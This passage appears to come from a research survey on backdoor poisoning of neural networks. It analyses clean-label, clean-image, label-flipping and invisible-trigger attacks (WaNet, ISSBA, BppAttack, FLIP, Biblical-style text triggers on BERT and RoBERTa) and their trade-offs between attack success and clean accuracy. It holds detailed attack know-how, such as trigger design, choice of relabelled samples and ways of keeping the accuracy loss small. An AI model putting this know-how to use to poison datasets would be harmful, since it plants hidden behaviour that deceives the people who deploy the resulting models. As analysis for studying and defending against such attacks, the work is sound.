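- The backdoor responds to the trigger in the same way with or without an image behind it: the average of $|d(v(x)) - d(x+v(x))|$ is at most $\tau$.

For example, training makes the backdoored network classify a bird image with the trigger as "bird". A clean network would not, because the trigger hides the bird, so the difference $d$ is large. It is also large for the trigger alone, because the backdoor responds in the same way without the image. Triggers on trucks resemble those on birds, so the backdoor responds to them too, both alone and with the truck behind them.

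Let $e_{\text{trig}}$ be the share of triggered images that the network does not assign to the target class. The bound has the form

$$e_{\text{trig}} \le \lambda\, O\!\left(\frac{\ell + R}{q} + r\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss on the poisoned training set, and $R$ measures how flexibly networks of this size can fit data. The remainder $r$ vanishes as $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ approach 0, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and $nq$ grows. For given $\ell$ and $R$, halving the number of poisoned images doubles the first term. Poisoning more of the class thus strengthens the guarantee for the trigger but weakens the one for clean images.

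Yu and colleagues tested the conditions on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and changes of at most 16 levels. A trigger designed only to hide the class had an ASR of 22%, and one designed only to be easy to separate from clean images had 30%. A trigger combining the two designs reached 93%. Random noise had an ASR of only 12%, close to the floor of 10%, but it reached 99% at 32 levels, so a strong enough trigger needed no special design. Clean accuracy was between 90% and 92% in all these tests.

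### When the loss falls on one class

To test the bound on clean images, Yu and colleagues poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class. They used random noise, a mixture with another photograph, and their own trigger, each at three strengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the faintest noise (8 levels) and averages over all nine versions, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

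| Poisoned images | Share of target class | Faint noise, all classes | Faint noise, target class | Nine versions, all classes | Nine versions, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 92 | 91 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92 | 91 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 91 | 90 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| 4,000 | 80% | 90 | 88 | 89.4 | 88.1 |

In all nine versions, accuracy on the target class was 2 to 5 points lower with 4,000 poisoned images than with 1,000. The losses are small, but they are unlikely to be due to chance because accuracy fell every time.

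The target class lost more accuracy than the average class, but most of the overall loss came from the other classes. The target is one of ten classes, so its average loss of 3.3 points accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.0 points lost overall. The other nine must have lost an average of about 1.9 points, although the attacker didn't alter their images. Yu and colleagues don't explain this. Learning a trigger can't be the whole cause, because accuracy fell about as much when each poisoned image contained a different second photograph and there was no fixed pattern to learn. The deletion test proposed earlier would measure how much of the loss comes from having fewer clean examples.

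If a loss does fall on the target class alone, overall accuracy shows little of it. Huynh and colleagues poisoned half the target class on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and in five of them clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of the clean network's 94.8%. These results don't rule out a 3-point loss confined to the target class, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and such a loss would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

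Measuring each class separately makes such a loss easier to find. With $K$ classes of equal size, the drop in the target class is $K$ times the drop in average accuracy, while the sampling error is only $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, because each class has $1/K$ of the test images. The ratio of the drop to the sampling error is therefore $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, or about three times for CIFAR-10. A user who doesn't know the target class has to check every class, which causes some false alarms.

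### Text in a Biblical style

Language models show a similar pattern. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of three training sets by rewriting texts in a Biblical style and leaving their labels correct. They chose texts that were hard for another model to classify. Clean accuracy stayed near 90% at every poisoning rate. On IMDB film reviews, ASR was already close to 100% at rates of 1% to 2%. On a set of hateful and harmless comments, it rose from 0 to only about 60% over the whole range and began to level off above 5%. ASR also began to level off above 5% on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences.

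The gap may come from the length of the texts. The film reviews average 234 words and the comments 18, so a style has much less room to show in a comment. The number of poisoned texts doesn't explain the gap, because the comments gave the lower ASR even though more of them were poisoned (about 770 at a rate of 10%, compared with 225 film reviews at 1%).

An accuracy near 90% is also weak evidence that poisoning did little harm. With the same style trigger at a rate of 2%, a BERT language model scored 86.2% on the comments, compared with 90.4% without poisoning, a difference of 84 of the 2,000 test comments. For another model, RoBERTa, 13 of the 16 results on this dataset were exactly 86.0%. This suggests that these networks gave every clean comment the same label and that 86% of the comments have that label. ASR was zero in 11 of the 13 cases, so the label was probably not the target class.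 If so, the networks misclassified every clean comment in the target class, but their overall accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

Poisoning may not be the cause, since a failed training run could produce the same result without it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found little difference in clean accuracy across three language models and three tasks, but this is also an overall figure.

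### Fewer images, better triggers

Attackers need far fewer correctly labelled images now than in 2019. All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10. The latest, from *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), are averages of five runs.

| Attack | Poisoned images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch, tested by Turner and colleagues | 1,250 | Above 50% for one target class in ten |
| Turner and colleagues, with the disturbance | 75 | Above 50% for half the target classes |
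| *Narcissus*, tested by Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 48% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 25 | 72% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 74% |

With 20 poisoned images, Yang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 94.1% for a clean network. At the same count, Turner's attack and *Narcissus* both had an ASR below 1%. The improvement comes from triggers that are easier to learn. Correct labels may still make the attack less effective. Testing this would require using the same trigger with wrong labels, as Turner and colleagues did with the patch.

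An attacker who keeps the labels correct can compensate by poisoning more images or using a stronger trigger, and a stronger trigger seems to help more. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, poisoning 300 images with a trigger of at most 8 levels gave an ASR of 14%. Poisoning 1,000 images raised it to 47%, while doubling the trigger's strength with 300 images raised it to 86%. Clean accuracy ranged from 90% to 93% and did not change steadily with the trigger's strength.

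A clean-label attack lowers clean accuracy mainly when it poisons a large share of its target class. This takes fewer images when classes are small, as in CIFAR-100.

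## What does it cost to leave the images unaltered?

Companies often pay outside workers to label their photographs. In a clean-image attack, a dishonest worker who cannot edit the images can still plant a backdoor by mislabelling some of them. The worker picks a feature that some images already have and gives those images the target label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If they are all labelled "bird", the network can learn to associate clouds with that label, which makes cloudiness the trigger.

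Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, introduced this kind of attack for networks that list every object in a picture. Their trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. ASR reached 98.2%, while mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a network recognises each kind of object, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public image collections for objects that could serve as triggers. For example, if an attacker relabels every table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. They wanted objects that appear often and alongside many others, since the attacker needs enough images to relabel, but a common object will also appear often in ordinary users' pictures.

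### Ordinary images that contain the trigger

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs were taken under clouds and show something other than a bird. A clean network with 94% accuracy classifies about 470 of them correctly. A network that has fully learned the backdoor classifies all 500 as birds. Even if its accuracy on the other photographs is unchanged, its clean accuracy falls from 94% to 89.3%. If only 50 photographs fit this description, accuracy falls by 0.47 percentage points.

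More generally, let $\gamma$ be the share of ordinary test images that have the feature and do not belong to the target class. Let $a$ be a clean network's accuracy on those images and $s$ the share of them that the backdoored network assigns to the target class. The backdoored network can classify at most $1-s$ of them correctly, so if its accuracy elsewhere stays the same,

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} \ge \gamma\,(a+s-1)$$

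In the BadNets attack, $\gamma$ is practically zero because ordinary photographs do not contain the black-and-white corner pattern.

The relevant $\gamma$ is the fraction of users' images that have the feature. If the attacker relabels the 0.5% of training images that have it, accuracy on a test set from the same source will fall by about half a point. For a user with the feature in 20% of their photographs, accuracy would fall by almost 19 points.

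### A brightness pattern in the corner

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* tests a less obvious feature, a brightness pattern in a 3-by-3-pixel corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker relabels the photographs in which the pattern is naturally strongest. The researchers measure a natural ASR on test images that already have the pattern, and a manual ASR on images that the attacker faintly alters to add the pattern.

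At a poisoning rate of 5%, a ResNet20 had a natural ASR of 89.9% and a manual ASR of 48.2%, while a small vision transformer had 62.7% and 39.1%. Both ASRs fell as the researchers lowered the poisoning rate from 5% to 2%. At 2%, most of the altered images no longer activated the backdoor, but images with a natural trigger were still likely to.

Every natural success is also an error on an ordinary image. At the 5% rate, about 4.5% of test images have the pattern and lie outside the target class. If a clean ResNet20 would classify 90% of them correctly, the backdoor costs at least

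$$0.045 \times (0.90 + 0.899 - 1) \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points of clean accuracy. The paper shows accuracy only as curves. It describes the drop at higher poisoning rates as quite slight, which is hard to square with this estimate.

At a 2% rate, the attack reduced clean accuracy, and the backdoor seldom worked on demand. The researchers also tried choosing a pattern that could be added to an image with a smaller change. This raised manual ASR and lowered natural ASR, both of which help the attacker.

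### A trigger that no training image contains

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, removed this overlap by using triggers that no training image contains. Their attack, FLIP, chooses wrong labels that change the network's weights in roughly the way triggered images would. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, averaged over ten runs. ASR is measured only on images of trucks, which the attacker wanted the network to classify as deer.

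| Wrong labels | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy drop (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | – | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 0.12 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 0.65 | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 1.70 | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 2.51 | 99.8% |

The last 500 wrong labels cost 0.81 points of clean accuracy and raised ASR by only 0.4 points.

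Clean accuracy fell even though ordinary images do not contain the wave pattern. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack at the 3% rate, with an ASR of 99.7% and a 3.1-point drop in clean accuracy. They found that 1,297 of the 1,500 mislabelled images were trucks, over a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. A network trained on these labels may learn to misclassify similar trucks, with or without the trigger.

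If so, the wrong labels should lower clean accuracy whether or not the backdoor works. With a patch in all four corners as the trigger, Jha and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 89.91% and an ASR of 99.9%. Dey and Islam used a patch in one corner and obtained almost the same clean accuracy, 89.94%, but an ASR of only 32.4%. Jha and colleagues also tried a three-pixel trigger, which reached an ASR of only 29.9% with 1,500 wrong labels. Clean accuracy still fell by 3.65 points, more than with either of the triggers that worked.

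### Did a better trigger break the trade-off?

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, looked for features that a network can learn from far fewer wrong labels. The AAAI conference published the paper in March 2026. These are its main figures, averaged over six datasets:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy drop |
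|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier clean-image attack | 10% | 50.9% | 8.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.5% | 92.1% | 0.6 points |

They train an image-generating network to find a feature that already varies within each class, is easy to recognise, and reveals little about the class. In colour photographs, this feature was mostly related to colour. The attacker relabels the few images in which the feature is strongest. At test time, the generator adds the feature to other images more strongly than it appeared in the relabelled ones, much as Turner and colleagues used faint patches in training and stronger ones at test time.

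The improvement in ASR is very large, but each wrong label reduced clean accuracy at least as much as before. The earlier attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points for every 1% of the data poisoned, and the new one lowered it by 1.2. Clean accuracy fell less overall because the new attack needed only a twentieth as many wrong labels.

The overlap formula predicts a loss of about this size. Xu and colleagues give their rate as a share of the images outside the target class, so 1% is 90 test images in CIFAR-10 and 99 in CIFAR-100. If the backdoored network misclassified all of them, it would lose about 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Its measured accuracies were 92.6% and 70.1%, compared with 93.9% and 71.0% for clean networks in a separate test, so the losses were 1.3 and 0.9 points. An attack with a blended trigger, apparently at the same 1% rate, had clean accuracies of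 93.7% and 70.9%. On these figures, leaving the images unaltered lowers clean accuracy by about a point at a 1% rate, though the clean-image attack also had the higher ASR on both datasets.

In a revision of July 2026, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on attack success. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the network fails to give the target label to a new image of the kind that the attacker relabelled. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between the triggered images and the relabelled ones, which is the largest difference in probability that the two groups can give to any event. Then

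$$\text{ASR} \ge 1-\delta-\epsilon$$

The bound does not cover clean accuracy, as they point out, but its first condition implies a loss of it. If the attacker relabels a share $p$ of the images outside the target class, about the same share of new images outside that class will be of the relabeled kind. The network classifies at most a fraction $\delta$ of these correctly, so accuracy outside the target class falls by at least $p(a-\delta)$, again assuming that other images are unaffected. A small $\delta$ therefore helps guarantee both a successful attack and a loss of clean accuracy. At $p = 0.5\%$ the loss is at most half a point, which few users would notice.

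The conference version describes the loss as directly proportional to the poisoning rate, while the revision says the two need not match exactly. The FLIP results support the revision's weaker wording, since the loss per 1% of wrong labels rose from 0.4 points at the lowest poisoning rate to about 0.85 points at the two highest.

The comparison with earlier attacks also depends on the dataset, because the averages include datasets on which those attacks hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues had already reached an ASR of 87.2% with a loss of 0.65 points, although they attacked only trucks, which is easier than attacking every class.

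The new attack still has some of the trade-off. Reducing the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered its ASR on CIFAR-100 from 92.1% to 45.9%, although ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 98.5%. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to estimate the colours of an image, its error on clean images rose by about 10% at a 1% poisoning rate and 22% at a 3% rate. On one set of photographs with several objects each, their attack had an ASR of 67.5%, compared with 87.5% for the object-combination attack. However, mean average precision on the attacked class was higher with their attack, at 93.5 compared with 74.8.

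Xu and colleagues also found that FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points overall but by 13.3 points in the attacked class. That class makes up a tenth of the test set, so it accounts for 1.33 of the 1.7 points. Their own attack mislabels images from every class except the target, and at a rate of 0.1% no class lost more than 0.5 points.

### Limited capacity or contradictory labels?

A larger network would not necessarily avoid these losses. Each training photograph has only one label, so a large enough network can fit them all, but the poisoned labels still conflict with the true labels that the user cares about.

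Suppose a share $\rho$ of the cloudy truck photographs are labeled "bird" and nothing else distinguishes them from the rest. The network makes the fewest errors on such data by answering "bird" if $\rho$ is above one half and "truck" if it is below. A perfect learner with unlimited capacity and data will therefore call all cloudy trucks birds if the attacker relabels every one of them. If the attacker relabels fewer than half, it will still call them trucks, so clouds will not work as a trigger.

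In practice, a large network might memorise each relabelled truck as an exception. Clean accuracy would then fall less, but natural ASR would also be lower because the network would not have learned to respond to clouds in new photographs.

An attacker can avoid this conflict by exaggerating the feature at test time. The poisoned labels contradict the true ones only at the strengths found in ordinary images, so a network could in principle classify a mildly tinted truck as a truck and a heavily tinted one as a bird. The training curves of Xu and colleagues suggest that something like this happens early in training. On CIFAR-10, ASR on the exaggerated test images neared 100% within four passes through the data, while ASR on the relabelled training images lagged behind. But the measured losses at a 1% rate suggest that by the end of training the network also misclassifies many ordinary images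 with the feature.

The FLIP experiments also give some evidence that a shortage of capacity does not cause the loss of clean accuracy. With 1,500 wrong labels and the wave trigger, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points in ResNet-32, 1.9 in ResNet-18 and 2.6 in VGG-19. The last two networks have more than twenty times as many weights as ResNet-32, so both should have lost much less if capacity were the cause, yet VGG-19 lost as much as ResNet-32. However, the three networks also differ in design, and the backdoor worked less well in the larger two, with ASRs of 82.4% and 69.5%. A cleaner test would be to widen a single design step by step while keeping the wrong labels fixed.

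## What does it cost to use an invisible trigger that differs from image to image?

An attacker can also alter each image differently, in ways that people hardly notice. Many defences search for a pattern that all the poisoned images share, so they can miss these changes. Three attacks of this kind appear in most comparisons.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, introduced ISSBA, which uses two networks trained together. An encoder hides a short text, such as the name of the target class, in a photograph that still looks almost the same, and a decoder recovers the text. Because the encoder fits the text to the photograph, the pixel changes differ from image to image. The attacker labels the encoded images as the target class and does not interfere with the classifier's training.

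Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. They draw random shifts for a coarse grid of points and smooth them into a field $M$, which gives a small shift for every position $p$. The warped image takes its brightness at $p$ from a nearby position in the original:

$$x'(p) = x\big(p + M(p)\big) \approx x(p) + \nabla x(p)\cdot M(p)$$

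The field is the same for every image, but the pixel changes differ because they depend on the gradient $\nabla x(p)$, which is large at edges and close to zero in plain areas. The changes therefore follow the outlines of whatever is in the picture.

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of colours. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels per colour channel, and BppAttack rounds each value to the nearest of 32:

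$$T(x) = \frac{255}{31}\,\text{round}\!\left(\frac{31\,x}{255}\right)$$

Rounding changes a pixel value by at most about four levels. The attack also spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which prevents visible bands of colour.

The last two attacks are hard to see. Wang and colleagues explained how each attack worked, then showed 40 people a mix of clean and altered traffic signs. The participants misjudged 49% of the images for BppAttack, about what guessing would give, 31% for WaNet and 5% for a visible patch. An invisible trigger can still change pixel values by a large amount. In ISSBA, the largest pixel change in an image was about 83 of 255 levels, compared with 23 for a blended trigger that Li and colleagues found easier to see.

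### What the original papers reported

The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images. Nguyen and Tran also poisoned 10%, but they warped another 20% with randomly altered fields and kept the correct labels on those. The network learns from these noise images to respond only to the attacker's particular warp.

| Attack | Dataset | Clean network | Backdoored network | ASR |
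|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | ImageNet, 200 classes | 85.8 | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| ISSBA | Faces of 100 people | 97.3 | 96.5 | 100 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 99.6 |
| WaNet | Traffic signs | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| BppAttack | CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| BppAttack | Traffic signs | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100 |

The 0.8-point drop in clean accuracy for ISSBA on faces is probably not typical. With three other people as the target, clean accuracy was between 97.2% and 97.6%, about the same as for the clean network. Li and colleagues also report that ASR was above 95% at a poisoning rate of 2%, and that clean accuracy hardly changed between poisoning rates of 2% and 10%.

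For WaNet, the clean networks in the table come from Wang and colleagues, so their training may have differed slightly from that of the backdoored networks. Nguyen and Tran repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with eight warping fields and measured an average clean accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, which suggests that the attack lowers clean accuracy by about half a point.

BppAttack shows a smaller drop. Wang and colleagues tried it on five network designs with CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell every time, by 0.15 to 0.42 points and by 0.27 on average. With noise of the size that Jordan measured, the standard error of that average would be about 0.09 points, so the drop is probably real. Clean accuracy stayed level as the poisoning rate rose from 2.5% to 30%.

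In both attacks, the attacker controls both the network's training and the data. Wang and colleagues found that networks had trouble learning such small changes through ordinary training, so they added images with a different faint disturbance, one that pushes a network towards the target class, and trained the network not to rely on it. A drop in clean accuracy could come from this added training rather than from the trigger.

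### Fixed versions of the same triggers

At a poisoning rate of 10%, ASR has usually levelled off, so these results do not show whether a varying trigger is harder to learn. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, using ISSBA and WaNet on 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. To make a fixed version of a trigger, they subtracted an original image from its poisoned version and added that difference to every image they poisoned. They made three fixed versions of each attack, using three randomly chosen images.

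At every poisoning rate, every version of the attack with a fixed trigger had a higher attack success rate in a ResNet-18 than the original, whose trigger varies from image to image. The gap was more than 30 percentage points at low poisoning rates such as 1%.

The comparison keeps the size of the pixel changes roughly constant, but probably not their visibility. WaNet's changes are hard to see because they follow the outlines in the picture. A fixed trigger made from the changes to a photograph of a dog could leave a faint outline of the dog on a photograph of a plain sky. The fixed triggers may therefore be easier to learn for the same reason that they are easier to see. The comparison also covers only ASR, not clean accuracy.

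### A theorem about similarity

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that varying triggers are harder to learn. They replace the deep network with kernel regression, which classifies an image by a weighted vote of the training images. The weight of each vote depends on how similar the two images are:

$$S(a,b) = e^{-\beta\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

The model's confidence in the target class is the share of the total weight that comes from images with the target label, including the poisoned ones.

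Let the trigger add $v$ to a test image $x$ and $v_j$ to a poisoned training image $x_j$. With a fixed trigger, $v = v_j$, so the trigger cancels out and the squared distance between the two images is just $\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2$. With a varying trigger it is

$$\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2 + \lVert v-v_j\rVert^2 + 2\,(v-v_j)\cdot(x-x_j)$$

The second term is positive, so it increases the distance and reduces the weight of the poisoned image's vote. By the theorem, average confidence in the target class is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with a varying one.

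This conclusion needs a condition on the third term, which can be negative. The printed proof drops the second term and then treats the third as nonnegative, which the theorem's assumptions do not guarantee. A trigger that fades each image a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to grey is a counterexample to this step. Its pixel changes vary from image to image, but the distance between two triggered images shrinks to $(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x_j\rVert$. The poisoned images then support one another more than they would with a fixed trigger. The argument works best for triggers unrelated to the content of the picture.

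Even where it holds, the theorem does not give the size of the difference or cover clean accuracy. It also compares raw pixels, whereas a deep network can learn features shared by quite different pixel changes. Li and colleagues tested this by adding to each test image a trigger the encoder had made for another image. On ImageNet, ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, but on faces it was still 98.1%. They suggest that a trigger made for one face works on another because faces are so similar. For the face network, ISSBA worked almost like a fixed trigger, even though its pixel changes varied.

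### Correct labels

When poisoned images keep their correct labels, the network can already recognise the object without the trigger, so a trigger that is hard to learn should work poorly. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 400 of the ImageNet photographs with correct labels, which is 80% of the target class and 0.8% of the training set. They then poisoned the same number with wrong labels. They repeated both tests on 8,000 face images of 20 people, with 320 images poisoned. They ran WaNet without its noise images. Accuracy drops are in percentage points and ASR is in per cent.

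| Data and network | Attack | Accuracy drop, wrong labels | ASR, wrong labels | Accuracy drop, correct labels | ASR, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | WaNet | 0.6 | 76.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ISSBA | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | WaNet | 0.4 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ISSBA | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Faces, VGG-16 | WaNet | 0.9 | 71.9 | 0.6 | 14.5 |
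| Faces, VGG-16 | ISSBA | 4.4 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | WaNet | 4.7 | 29.3 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | ISSBA | 7.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

On ImageNet, neither WaNet nor ISSBA had an ASR above 2.16% with correct labels. The labels clearly made the difference for WaNet, since the same number of wrongly labelled images gave an ASR of 41% or 76%. ISSBA also failed with wrong labels, so we can't infer much about the effect of labels from its results. It probably needed more poisoned images. It worked for Li and colleagues at a 2% poisoning rate, but they used 2,000 poisoned images, five times as many as in these tests.

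Zhu and colleagues then tried stronger triggers with correct labels. Quadrupling WaNet's warping strength from 0.5 to 2 raised its ASR from 1.4% to 60% but left visible distortions. Clean accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 79.5%. Making ISSBA's pixel changes eight times as large raised its ASR only to 1.5%.

A trigger that varies from image to image can succeed with correct labels if it is strong enough. Zhu and colleagues propose an attack in which an image editor gives people purple hair or turns photographs into oil paintings, and its ASR was between 59% and 81%. These changes are easy to see but do not look like tampering, so the attacker can make them strong. ISSBA and WaNet therefore fail at their usual strengths because their triggers are faint as well as variable.

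### Accuracy losses that the trigger cannot explain

Some of the accuracy drops in this experiment are too large for the poisoned images to have caused in any obvious way. ISSBA with correct labels lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.2 points. The target class is one of 100, so even a network that misclassified every image in it would lose only about 0.8 points. The other classes must have lost accuracy too, although the attacker did not alter their images.

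The strength of the trigger made no difference to this loss. Clean accuracy was between 77.6% and 77.8% at every strength of ISSBA. With the oil-painting trigger, it was between 82.3% and 82.6%, whatever the painting style or target class. The clean network scored 79.8%, which is about two points higher than with ISSBA but between two and three points lower than with the oil-painting trigger.

The gain seems more likely to come from a difference in how the software for each attack prepared the images or trained the network than from the paintings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the paintings helped by giving the network more varied training images, but the attack changed only 400 of 50,000 photographs, and a gain of more than two points from so few would be surprising. If the software did cause the gain, a two-point gap between an attack and the clean network in this experiment is weak evidence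 of how much the trigger lowers accuracy.

On faces, wrong labels seem to have done some harm. In all four pairs, clean accuracy dropped more with wrong labels than with correct ones, by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The smallest drop with wrong labels, 0.9 points, was in the only network where the backdoor worked well. This fits the earlier suggestion that wrong labels do more damage when the network has not learned the trigger that explains them. The evidence is weak, since there was only one run each and only 2,000 test images.

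### WaNet on CIFAR-100

Tajalli and colleagues trained networks with two visible and two nearly invisible triggers under the same protocol. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for a ResNet18. The low poisoning rate was 0.3%, except for WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10, where it was 2% because the network had trouble learning them at 0.3%. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

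| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5 / 100 | 72.9 / 100 | 58.4 / 100 | 88.3 / 100 |
| BadNets | Low | 94.7 / 100 | 73.5 / 99.8 | 59.1 / 94.0 | 88.1 / 86.7 |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3 / 99.8 | 72.4 / 99.7 | 58.2 / 99.4 | 88.6 / 98.9 |
| Blend | Low | 94.8 / 94.8 | 73.6 / 88.6 | 58.7 / 84.2 | 88.6 / 73.5 |
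| BppAttack | 5% | 94.4 / 99.8 | 73.0 / 99.9 | 59.4 / 98.4 | 88.9 / 73.6 |
| BppAttack | Low | 94.6 / 69.5 | 73.0 / 88.0 | 58.6 / 4.7 | 88.3 / 1.0 |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.4 / 98.5 | 66.8 / 99.8 | 57.9 / 99.9 | 86.6 / 97.2 |
| WaNet | Low | 93.5 / 95.3 | 66.6 / 91.7 | 58.6 / 87.9 | 79.1 / 61.0 |

BppAttack's main drawback is a lower attack success rate. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, it almost never worked on TinyImageNet or Imagenette, where BadNets succeeded 94% and 87% of the time. Its clean accuracy was never more than 0.7 points below the clean network's.

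WaNet reduced clean accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, it did so by 6.5 points at the 5% poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues trained each network only once, but accuracy usually varies far less than that between runs. In a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, WaNet reduced clean accuracy from 93.5% to 88.9%, while the other three attacks left it at 93.1% or higher.

The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 did not shrink with the number of poisoned images. It was 6.5 points at a poisoning rate of 5% and 6.7 points at 0.3%, where a loss proportional to the rate would have been 0.4 points. This suggests that the poisoned images did not cause the loss. On Imagenette, the loss grew from 1.1 to 8.6 points as the poisoning rate fell.

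The faintness of the trigger does not explain the loss either. On CIFAR-100, BppAttack's largest pixel change per image averaged about 5 levels, compared with 45 for WaNet, but it lost only 0.3 points. BppAttack's pixel changes also vary from image to image, so variation alone is not the cause.

On Imagenette, clean accuracy was higher where the backdoor worked better. It was 86.6% with an ASR of 97% and 79.1% with an ASR of 61%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a learned backdoor took up a fixed amount of the network's capacity whatever the poisoning rate, because the loss would then be largest where the backdoor worked best. In the ImageNet experiment of Zhu and colleagues, a WaNet backdoor with an ASR of 76% came with a loss of only 0.6 points, though those networks had already trained on the full ImageNet collection.

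### Noise images or the rest of the training?

The remaining possible explanation is WaNet's training procedure. Its noise images are an obvious candidate because the original attack uses twice as many of them as poisoned images, as Abad and colleagues also describe. Whether they can explain the constant loss depends on how their number changed with the poisoning rate. If 20% of the training images were noise images at both rates, they could have caused the same loss both times. If there were always two for each poisoned image, their share fell from 10% to 0.6%, and they would explain a constant loss no better than the poisoned images do. Tajalli and colleagues used BackdoorBench's implementation, but their article does not state the share of noise images.

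The original experiments give little reason to blame the noise images. Nguyen and Tran trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without them and found similar clean accuracy and ASR. The backdoor was easier to detect without noise images. That network had learned small pixel artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself, and a defence that reconstructs triggers found the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 network trained with noise images also classified 93.6% of randomly warped test images correctly, only 0.6 percentage points fewer than unwarped ones, so learning to handle the warps does not seem to have been very difficult. CIFAR-100 might be different, because it has a tenth as many images per class and many classes that look alike.

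Data augmentation could also matter. Nguyen and Tran randomly cropped, rotated and flipped their CIFAR-10 training images. If an implementation of WaNet rotates its images but the clean network's training does not, the two networks will differ even without any poison. Adding poison batch by batch during training is an unlikely cause, since Tajalli and colleagues also did this for BppAttack and for an attack that changes the image's style. On CIFAR-100, the style attack had a clean accuracy of 73.6%, slightly above the clean network's.

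The constant loss suggests that WaNet's training procedure is responsible, but the published results do not show which part of it. A researcher could test this by running WaNet's own training code on CIFAR-100 in four versions, each with several random seeds: with neither poisoned nor noise images, with only noise images, with only poisoned images, and with both. If the first version scores about 67%, neither the backdoor nor the noise images cause the loss. A fifth version could match the one with only poisoned images but replace the warp with the fixed pixel changes from a single image, as Zhu and colleagues did. Comparing the clean accuracy of these two versions would show whether a trigger that varies between images lowers it more than a fixed trigger does.

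## What does theory say about trading poisoned examples against trigger strength?

An attacker who poisons fewer examples can compensate with a stronger trigger, but the experiments measured this tradeoff for only a few networks and trigger patterns. Theorists have derived it for a much simpler problem with two classes.

### Two classes and a shifted cluster

We can treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Images of trucks form a cloud around the point $\mu$, and images of birds form one around $-\mu$. Both clouds follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much images of one class vary in each direction.

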